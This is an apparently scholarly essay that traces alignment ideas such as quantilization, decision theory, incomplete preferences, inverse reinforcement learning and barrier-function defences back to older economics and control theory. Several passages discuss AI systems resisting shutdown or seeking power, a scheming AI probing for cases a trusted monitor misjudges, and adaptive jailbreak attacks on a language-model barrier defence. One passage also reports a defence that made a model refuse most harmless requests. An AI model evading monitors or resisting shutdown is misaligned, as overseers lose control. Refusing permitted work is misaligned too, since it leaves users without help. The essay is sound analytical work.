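MIRI describes quantilization as a formalization of satisficing, which credits Simon's idea but obscures how much the two differ. Simon's agent settles for a good-enough option because it lacks the information and computing power to find the best one. A quantilizer may have all the computing power it needs, but it limits its optimization because its goal may be wrong. This saves little effort, since it must rank the actions before choosing one.

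Satisficing and quantilizing are different concepts because the two procedures pick out different cases. A different purpose alone would not be enough, since an engineer who stops training a network early to save money follows the same procedure as one who stops early to avoid overfitting. A system that makes every possible paperclip because that was the first acceptable plan is satisficing but not quantilizing. If every available plan falls below the aspiration level, a quantilizer still draws one from the top 1%, while a satisficer keeps looking or lowers the level. The results for one also don't carry over to the other. Simon's rule for the price of a house doesn't help choose q, and a satisficer's threshold alone doesn't guarantee the 1/q bound.

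Research on satisficing under uncertainty comes somewhat closer to the quantilizer, because its cruder rules also protect the agent against a mistaken model. But researchers judge those rules by the agent's own aims, such as profit or accurate prediction, while Taylor's bound concerns harms that the agent's aims leave out. The quantilizer is therefore a new concept derived from an acknowledged earlier one, although part of its mathematics is familiar from finance. The quantilizer's expected utility is the average over the best fraction q of the base distribution, and banks have long measured risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst fraction.

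"Mild optimization" is less clearly a separate concept. It names a goal for designers, and early stopping, satisficing and quantilizing are all attempts to reach it. The phrase is still useful because neither "bounded rationality" nor "bounded optimality" refers to deliberately optimizing less than one could.

### Satisficing by way of ecological economics

Satisficing returned to AI in 2026 from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth too, and proposes replacing optimizing with satisficing. It uses Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as a guide, which combines minimum standards for human needs with upper limits on environmental damage. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a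 disaster from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one told to maximize GDP.

O'Neill and colleagues take satisficing from Herman Daly's *Steady-State Economics* (1977), and their main reference list includes neither Simon nor Taylor. They credit an intermediate source but overlook earlier work that bears on their argument. They say that satisficing is more than a feasibility problem because it means meeting several thresholds at once, and exceeding one can't make up for missing another. Simon's 1955 paper already has that rule, with a separate threshold kᵢ for each value, and Simon still treated satisficing as a test of feasibility.

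A more serious omission is that O'Neill and colleagues don't discuss Bostrom's suggestion of satisficing or the flaw he saw in it, although they cite his *Superintelligence* for the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Their upper limits partly answer his objection, since turning the planet into paperclips would breach several of them. But a plan that met every threshold by means nobody had thought to forbid, such as mass deception, would still pass. Their proposed caps on energy use and computing power don't depend on the AI's goal, so they would restrain a maximizer too.

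### Agents inside the world they reason about

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use *embedded agency* for the problems an agent faces when it is part of its own environment. They contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model. It is made of the same material as that world, so the world can change or copy it, and it may have to reason about itself.

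Part of this is bounded rationality. An agent smaller than its world can't store a complete model of it or work out every consequence of what it knows. (Garrabrant and others had already addressed the second difficulty in 2016 with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.) Simon even wrote that some of what we call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin" of the organism, meaning that its speed and computing capacity limit its choices just as outside facts do. But he treated these limits as given, and his agent doesn't need a theory of itself.

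The older theory of bounded optimality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, doesn't cover cases where a program's code affects the world other than through the program's actions. In their model, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action, so two programs that would always act alike get the same score. But an inspector might read the code of trading programs and shut down any that contain a forbidden routine, even one that never runs. Two programs could then respond identically to everything they observe and get the same score, even though only one would survive the inspection.

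Russell and Subramanian's machine is also a fixed interpreter that nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite. An embedded agent may have to consider whether a change to its own code would preserve its goals, or whether it can trust a more capable successor. They came close to these questions in their conclusion, where they noted that a learning agent with limited memory would have to keep rewriting itself, but they left that case for later work. In their experiments, the learning algorithm stayed outside the agent.

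## Decision theory and the representation of preferences

An agent whose code others can inspect may also face someone who can predict its choices. Philosophers have debated such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In it, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she has already filled the boxes and left.

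*Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would cause. Taking both boxes can't change what is in them and always brings an extra $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, so an evidential decision theorist takes only one. One-boxers end up richer on average, with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

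### Functional decision theory and resolute choice

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of that function, so her prediction matches the agent's decision much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the function's output were different, her prediction would be too, so the agent should take one box.

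Functional decision theory also differs from evidential decision theory in an old puzzle called the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, and therefore of cancer. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking would smoke, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decision and so the choice has no effect on who gets cancer.

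Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and do( ) the operation of setting a variable and recomputing everything that depends on it. A causal decision theorist picks the act a that maximises

E[V | do(act = a), observed x]

while a functional one maximises

E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

where F is the agent's own decision function. The observation x has moved. In the second formula it is only an input to the function, so the agent doesn't discard the possibilities in which she would have seen something else. This is also the main idea of *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formalise their own theory with policies too, though they use single acts in the paper.

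How a decision theory treats the agent's observations matters in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An agent who would leave it gets about $990,000 on average, and one who would take both boxes gets $11,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists would take both on seeing the million, so the predictor rarely puts it in for them, while a functional decision theorist would leave the $1,000.

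Critics say that the philosopher Edward McClennen had the idea behind functional decision theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), under the name *resolute choice*. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if reconsidering would favour dropping it. Resolute choice and functional decision theory recommend the same action in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she is very good at detecting lies. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. A resolute chooser and a functional decision theorist would both promise to pay and then do so. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory can't promise honestly, so the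 driver leaves them behind.

Resolute choice and functional decision theory share only the rule that an agent should follow the plan that was best at the start. They can give different answers when the agent never had a chance to plan. Suppose someone first hears about the transparent boxes when she can already see the million dollars. If she is a resolute chooser, she has no plan to stick to and may take both boxes. If she follows functional decision theory, she still leaves the $1,000, because she acts as she would have committed herself to act. Resolute choice also covers cases that the newer theories don't, such as a person who expects her tastes to change and plans against her later self. Functional decision theory has no rule for that conflict because it takes a single utility function as given.

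### Spohn's causal one-boxer

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues for one-boxing without giving up causal decision theory. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976 but had come to think it was self-pitying to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

Spohn's argument starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By the next day you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn objected that the usual causal diagrams include the act and the scan but omit the decision. When the diagram includes the decision, it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The best decision is then to drink, since $10,000 outweighs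 a few hours of illness, and someone who has really decided doesn't reconsider the next day.

The same diagram applies to Newcomb's problem, with the prediction in place of the scan. It involves no backward causation, but if the agent hears of the game only after the predictor has left, it is hard to see how the decision could have caused the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, though he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

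A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins separates his argument from functional decision theory. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. They sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares would have them cooperate, since one function determines both acts. Spohn's diagram doesn't fit, because neither twin's decision causes anything in the other room. What the twins share lies further back, in whatever made them alike. Spohn discusses this structure for Newcomb's problem, where Ellery Eells had proposed it in 1982, and agrees that it favours taking both boxes: an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more from the correlation. The same reasoning would have the twins defect. (Spohn treated games separately, with what he calls dependency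 equilibria, and there he does defend cooperation.)

Functional decision theory covers more cases than Spohn's theory, but it requires knowing what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory way of working this out. Spohn's full diagrams use only ordinary causal arrows, and where a predictor actually reads an existing intention, his theory reaches the same answer more simply.

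Spohn presented a first version of his argument in April 2003. As Muehlhauser noted in 2012, Yudkowsky had probably not come across Spohn's theory when he developed his own, so he probably arrived at a similar argument for one-boxing independently. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists Spohn's paper in its references, and Yudkowsky and Soares name Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier among those who had explored similar ideas. They also call their theory "entirely new", which is too strong, but their narrower claim to have put these ideas into one simple rule is more defensible.

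### Two utilities and a veto

All these decision theories assume that an agent can score every outcome with a single number. This requires *completeness*, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1962, Robert Aumann published a utility theory without this axiom, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory.

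A *preferential gap* differs from indifference in that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two $10 notes will prefer whichever one comes with an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

Suppose two friends are looking for a flat to share and count one flat as better than another only if both score it higher.

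| Flat | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A− (flat A at a higher rent) | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A is better than A− because both of its scores are higher. There is a gap between A and B because each has one higher score. Raising the rent on A turns it into A−, but there is still a gap between A− and B. This shows that the friends are not indifferent between A and B, because if they were, they would prefer B to A−.

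Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that this pattern is general. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms except completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in the set

Neither A nor B is better than C for both friends, but a coin toss between A and B is. It gives each friend an expected score of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, compared with 3 from C. A ranking of the flats alone can't show this because it doesn't include lotteries.

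*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) presents much the same picture, using the example of an agent that has either pepperoni or mushroom pizza and won't trade it for the other. Wentworth showed that a committee can represent any such preferences, provided that they contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function and a veto, and the committee accepts a trade only if it leaves no member worse off. The smallest number of members needed is what mathematicians call the order dimension of the preference ordering.

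Wentworth names none of the economists who had worked on incomplete preferences. He introduces a "weak utility" function, which ranks options correctly wherever the agent has a preference and arbitrarily elsewhere, and says he knows of no standard term for it. Aumann's 1962 paper is about such functions, which economists now call Aumann or Richter–Peleg utilities. Wentworth's committee keeps what it has unless every member agrees to a change. Truman Bewley built a theory on the same rule in 1986, with a set of probabilities in place of Wentworth's set of utilities, and called the tendency to stay put *inertia*. The committee also had a precedent, since Dubra and his co-authors motivated their work partly by decision-makers who are in fact several agents with different objectives, such as coalitions.

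This looks like independent rediscovery, and it had a small drawback. Wentworth ends by conjecturing that a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers is still enough when there is uncertainty, and calls this "a wide-open problem". Nau had already solved a closely related problem, for preferences that don't depend on the past, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). He dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtained a set of expected utilities. With a stronger version of one remaining axiom, each member of the set is a probability distribution paired with a utility function, which is what a Bayesian committee member needs.

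But Wentworth's conjecture is about *path-dependent* systems, whose preferences vary with how they reached their present state, and Nau's abstract doesn't mention path dependence. In Wentworth's example, a market, the trades it will make depend on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends on past trades, so no single utility function describes it. To handle this, he splits each visible state into several hidden ones and applies the committee result to the larger set. He also suggests that human minds may contain such committees. The theorem can't establish that, since it shows only that a committee would behave the same way, whatever the system contains.

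Economists have moved on to measuring incomplete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that options whose ranges overlap may be incomparable. They show that aggregate choices alone can bound the distribution of these utilities among consumers. To reject the hypothesis that everybody's preferences are complete, they use an instrumental variable, roughly an outside factor unrelated to people's unobserved tastes. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

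### Sets of probabilities

Bewley's agent has one utility function and many probability distributions, which leads to the last of the three pairs. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays $100 on red has an expected value of $33.33, but the expected value of the same bet on black could be anywhere from $0 to $66.67.

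In the theory of *imprecise probability*, which Peter Walley set out at length in 1991, an agent may leave the two bets unranked. Its lower probability for black is 0 and its upper probability is 2/3. It buys the bet on black only below the bet's lowest expected value and sells it only above the highest. At prices in between, it need not do either, so its preferences are incomplete. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) made the ranking complete again with *maxmin expected utility*, which values each option at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. By that rule the bet on red is better, because it is valued at $33.33 and the bet on black at $0.

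*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing on the Alignment Forum in 2020, uses the maxmin rule too. They wanted a theory of learning for embedded agents. A Bayesian learner has good guarantees if one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent smaller than its world may have only false hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it can specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. The agent then plans for the worst case among the sequences that fit.

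An agent that uses a set of probabilities can abandon its own plan when it learns something. Suppose the bettor at the urn receives $100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise must choose between red and black. Before the draw, planning to choose black guarantees an expected $66.67, because black and yellow together always make up 60 balls, while planning to choose red guarantees only $33.33. Then a referee announces that the ball isn't yellow. If the bettor updates each distribution separately, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the bettor abandons the plan to choose black.

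Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching to each distribution a constant for what the agent would have received in the cases now excluded. If there are y yellow balls, the constant is 100y/90. Choosing black is then worth 100(60 − y)/90 + 100y/90 = 66.67 whatever y is, while choosing red is worth only 33.33 in the worst case, so the bettor sticks to black. This makes the agent updateless, as in Dai's theory. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied update rules of this kind, in which the agent fills in a payoff for the event that didn't happen.

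Kosoy and Appel present their work as building on imprecise probability, so the term "infra-Bayesianism" belongs to what they added. The largest addition is the learning theory, which bounds how much an agent loses while it finds out which partial hypothesis is true. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which largely uses Walley's vocabulary, considers a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines. Each machine has a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may pick a different one every round. The paper gives an algorithm whose losses, measured against the best worst-case guarantee, stay within a proved limit for certain classes of machine.

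### Theorems cited for the wrong conclusion

Elsewhere on the same forums, writers relied on completeness for years without noticing it. That is the charge made by EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). EJT is the forum name of the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He sets out the argument under attack roughly as follows:

1. There are *coherence theorems*, by which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
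2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will be representable as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers often add that such maximisers would seek power and resist being switched off, which is why the argument matters for forecasts of AI risk.

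Thornley denies the first premise. He goes through the theorems that people had cited for it:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It has nothing to do with dominated strategies, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey.
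- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but only for agents whose *beliefs* break the rules of probability. Cox's theorem is about beliefs too.
- The complete class theorem does connect dominance with expected utility. But it starts from an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive. (Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.)

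Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom. By Thornley's account, the error then went uncorrected for more than a decade, although Aumann had published doubts about the axiom in 1962.

The first premise could still be true if some other argument showed that agents with gaps lose out. The usual candidate is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. For example, suppose the friends can take flat A or wait and then choose between B and A−. Since they don't prefer A to B, they might wait. Since they don't prefer B to A−, they might then take A− and pay a higher rent for the flat they could have had by choosing A.

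Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one turned down earlier. Under this policy, the friends must take B once they have passed up A. The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that strict preference is transitive and the agent knows what is coming and thinks ahead. Suppose instead that B were worse than A, so that the policy ruled it out and left only an option D that was worse than B. Then D would also be worse than A. Since everything on offer after waiting would be worse than A, an agent that thought ahead would have taken A at the start.

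The policy is close to resolute choice, since an earlier decision restricts a later one, and it faces an old objection. In a 2022 book on money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still available. McClennen rejected that principle. Thornley replies that, whether or not the principle is correct, the AI argument depends on a prediction that advanced systems *will in fact* ignore their past choices, and he sees no reason to expect that.

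Many commenters disliked the title. One took "coherence theorem" to mean any theorem that derives some property of an agent from principles the agent follows, and by that definition there are plenty. Thornley was willing to give up the phrase, but the first premise is false whatever the theorems are called. Others objected that nobody had made the claim he was attacking, since some of the writers he quotes add that the bad situations may never arise. This objection misses his point, because he denies that any such situation has to exist.

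A more serious reply is that decision theory is about behaviour. An agent that remembers what it turned down, and chooses accordingly, will in time look as if it had complete preferences. Thornley grants that this could happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but it might take a very long time. Once an agent has chosen A over B, it must rank A above a worsened B, but it may still have a preferential gap between A and B.

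Commenters also found limits to the policy. Suppose the agent turns down X for a gamble that looked better, and the gamble goes badly. If someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, the policy forbids accepting it, even though it is better than what the agent has. Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only until some uncertainty is resolved. In a side discussion about transitivity, he said he had become less sure that we can assume an advanced AI knows its future trades. Without that assumption, the case for transitive preferences is stronger. He argued that the case for complete preferences is strengthened less, because an agent with complete preferences can also end up with a dominated outcome if it is wrong about what comes next.

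Wentworth, whose own agent has gaps in its preferences, came to the opposite view. He and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems against this claim. The dispute then moved to *trammelling*, the worry that a policy like Thornley's gradually removes options that the agent's preferences alone would have left open. One critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that it redefines trammelling and that its proposal merely does all the trammelling at the first step. That would be harmless for an agent that only needs to avoid losses, but it matters to anyone who wants the gaps to last. Thornley does, because he hopes to use them to keep an AI from resisting shutdown.

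## Control theory and safe reinforcement learning

Thornley asks whether a sensible agent has to be maximising something. Control engineering has a similar question, with an exact answer for simple systems. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine or process where somebody wants it, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Several methods for making AI systems safe have older counterparts in control theory. Researchers kept the old names for some and coined new ones for others.

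### A controller for a leaning pole

Imagine a motor that keeps a pole upright. The *state* x is how far the pole leans, and the *input* u is the motor's push. A leaning pole leans further if nothing pushes it back, so a crude model is

x′ = ax + bu

Here x′ is the rate at which the lean changes, a is how fast it grows by itself, and b is how strongly the push acts on it. A *feedback controller* measures the state and sets the input from it. The simplest rule is u = −kx, which pushes against the lean in proportion to its size. Substituting this gives x′ = (a − bk)x, so if bk is greater than a, the lean shrinks toward zero and the system is *stable*. With a = b = 1, any k above 1 makes the system stable.

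To choose among stable controllers, engineers add up a *cost* over time, here qx² + ru², where q is the price of leaning and r the price of effort. With a = b = 1 and a starting lean of 1, the total comes to

(q + rk²) / (2(k − 1))

If q = 3 and r = 1, the total is 3.5 for k = 2, 3 for k = 3 and about 3.17 for k = 4. The minimum is at k = 3. In reinforcement learning terms, the rule u = −kx is a policy, and the cost is a reward function with its sign reversed.

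### From behaviour back to cost

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy as given, looked for the criterion it optimizes, and solved some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) gave a complete analysis of this problem for linear systems with one input and quadratic costs.

The pole is the smallest case of Kalman's problem. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

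q/r = ((bk − a)² − a²) / b²

With a = b = 1 and k = 3, the ratio is 4 − 1 = 3, which matches the weights above. But an observer can recover only the ratio, since weights of 300 and 100 lead to the same controller as 3 and 1. The difference in scale matters once somebody adds a third term, such as a fixed penalty for motor wear, which would dominate the smaller pair of weights but have little effect beside the larger pair.

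With k = 1.5, the pole still returns to upright, but the ratio is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the cost would have to reward leaning. A controller can therefore stabilise the pole without minimising any cost of this form with q of zero or more. Even if only effort counted, k = 1.5 would do worse than k = 2, with a total of 2.25 against 2, because the weaker push has to go on for longer.

Kalman proved more generally that a stable control law is optimal if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means feedback must never make the system more sensitive to variations in its components. For the pole, the condition reduces to (bk − a)² ≥ a².

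The answer depends on which costs one allows. If the cost may include the product of x and u, it can be (u + 1.5x)², which is zero for k = 1.5 and positive for every other k. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) noted that with a free choice of cost, even an unstable system could count as optimal. They adopted Kalman's restrictions to exclude such trivial answers.

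Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked the same question about *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Usually very many qualify, and a reward of zero everywhere always does. They called this "degeneracy" and proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. Two of their three algorithms need the whole policy, as Kalman's method did, but the third needs only a finite record of behaviour.

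The newer problem therefore generalises Kalman's to other kinds of system and to limited data. One of its stated uses is finding out what reward a natural system optimises. Obermayer and Muckler, who worked for a NASA contractor, had already tried this by applying Kalman's method to mathematical models of human operators, but they called their data inconclusive.

Ng and Russell's abstract doesn't use the older name, "inverse optimal control". The 2011 entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning, which Ng co-wrote, lists that name as a synonym but includes nothing by Kalman in its recommended reading. In *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), Bagnell preferred the older name and pointed readers to Kalman. He found the newer name "somewhat misleading" because reinforcement learning deals with an unknown system, whereas these methods typically assume a known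 one. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) also credits Kalman but, unlike Bagnell, says that inverse reinforcement learning does not assume known dynamics.

The two names, inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, have also caused a mistake. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that inverse optimal control aims to learn a function from states to actions. Kalman started from that function, the control law, and looked for the cost function. The survey commits the jangle fallacy by assigning different aims to the two names. Its description of inverse optimal control better fits some of the newer work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010) had already noted that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms aim to recover only the control law.

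Kalman's second result matters for alignment because *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what it is. Suppose the robot watches someone balance the pole with k = 1.5 and assumes a cost of the form qx² + ru². The closest fit with q ≥ 0 is q = 0, so the robot would conclude that the person doesn't mind the pole leaning.

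### Limits on averages and limits on actions

Another way to make a system safe is to leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the system may do. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers how to find a policy that maximises expected reward while keeping one or more other expected totals below set limits.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 on a fast route that averages one near-miss per trip, and 4 on a slow route that has none. If the limit is an average of 0.25 near-misses per trip, the robot maximizes its average reward by taking the fast route a quarter of the time, which earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this mixture, because the robot does better on the fast route if the penalty is below 6 per near-miss and on the slow route if it is above 6. For finite systems with known probabilities, a linear program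 finds the best policy, including the right mixture.

*Constrained policy optimization*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses the same problem for policies that are neural networks. It changes the policy in small steps and tries to keep each new policy within the limits, but the limits hold only approximately during training because the algorithm has to estimate the effect of each step. Achiam and colleagues cited Altman and kept his name for the problem, but coined a name for their algorithm.

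A limit on an average still permits individual accidents. *Shielding*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018, restricts each action instead. The designer writes a safety requirement in formal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program uses both to construct a shield that prevents the learner from violating the requirement. One version of the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, and the other replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

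The first version closely matches the *supervisory control* that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham described in 1987. Their supervisor observes discrete events in a system and can forbid some of them but not others. Suppose one machine puts parts into a tray that holds one part, and a second machine takes them out. The supervisor can stop the first machine from starting a part but not from finishing one, so it must forbid a start whenever the tray is full, even though starting does no harm by itself. Ramadge and Wonham showed how to find the least restrictive supervisor that still guarantees the system meets its requirement.

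The results from supervisory control carry over to the list of safe actions if the model of the environment is right. The second version of shielding also chooses a replacement for an unsafe action, which a supervisor can't do because it only forbids events. Alshiekh and colleagues also had to ask when a learner will still converge on a good policy with a shield in place, a question that doesn't arise for a system that doesn't learn. The word "shield" came from work on software and hardware verification that Roderick Bloem and colleagues published in 2015. It is less clear how much the shield's inventors took from supervisory control.

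The replacement version is closer to the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, well-tested one before the system reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. If a = b = 1 and the pole's motor can't push harder than 2, no controller can save a pole that leans by more than 2. The monitor has to switch before the pole leans that far, however well the complex controller seems to be doing.

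Proposals to have a weaker, trusted AI monitor a stronger one resemble Sha's Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. But the complex controller is merely unreliable, whereas a scheming AI might seek out cases that the monitor misjudges. The designer of a Simplex system also has to know which states are recoverable, and nobody can specify these for a language model with internet access.

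### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers can often prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. They look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For the pole with k = 3, x² is such a function. Its rate of change is 2x times −2x, or −4x², which is negative unless the pole is upright.

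A *barrier function* h deals with safety instead of stability. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge, and the controller must keep

h′ ≥ −αh

for some positive α. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, so a system that starts inside the region never leaves. Far from the edge, the rule hardly restricts the controller.

Language model researchers borrowed these methods and kept their names. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calls barrier functions a standard tool of control theory and cites earlier work on them. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a combination of the two ideas.

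### Does alignment need formal control theory?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed far too little from control theory. He says much of their work consists of observations about particular models, and that these observations are hard to compare or generalise, whereas control theory offers proofs about how a system will behave under uncertainty. He cites work on shielding but not supervisory control, Simplex or Altman's book, three of the closest precedents for what he recommends.

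Perrier illustrates the approach by treating training as a control problem. The state is the list of the model's weights, the input is the change made at each training step, and the output is a safety score. He assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the weights plus noise. Standard theory then gives the best way to estimate the state and the best feedback rule. (As printed, the rule steers every weight towards zero instead of its target, a slip that is easy to correct.)

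The example's cost function penalises the distance between the current weights and a target set of weights, but a developer who knew the target would already have the desired model. Perrier also hopes that control theory's precise objectives will help against reward hacking. But control engineers also had trouble choosing objectives. Obermayer and Muckler described designers who tried one cost function after another until the result looked good. They wrote that the theory leaves the engineer to define what is optimal, "an obligation he can only imperfectly fulfill".

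Perrier anticipates a broader objection that language models have billions of parameters, behave in highly nonlinear ways, and are hard to model formally. Cyberneticists had long linked good regulation to having a model of the system being regulated, most famously in the good regulator theorem, and most of the guarantees in this section require such a model. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. That is true for many machines, but robust control requires a limit on the model's error, and nobody knows that limit for a large language model.

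Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling only one step at a time. They work with a language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that it computes internally for each token:

1. They collect hidden states from safe and unsafe answers, and label every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe.
2. They train small neural networks to act as barrier functions, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.
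3. When a barrier turns negative during generation, they make the smallest change to the hidden state's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

The table shows results for four fairly small models. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that drew out harmful answers, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems. In adaptive attacks, the attacker optimises the attack against the defence.

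| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The defence is impressive in practice and adds only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model, but the theorem behind it guarantees much less. The theorem covers hidden states rather than text, and it holds only as far as the trained barriers separate safe from unsafe. A trained barrier is a proxy for safety, and the adaptive attacks probably succeed by finding harmful answers that it scores as safe. With α = 0.01, the value used for the table, the condition also requires a violation to shrink by only 1% per token. Raising α to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on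 Qwen2-1.5B to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%.

Singh and colleagues instead kept a full model of the system, which required them to study an idealised version. They treat a language model's layers as a continuous flow through time, and steer the last token by adjusting the first. An ordinary barrier lets the output come arbitrarily close to the limit on toxicity, but theirs grows without bound near a chosen margin, so the output should never come closer to the limit than that margin.

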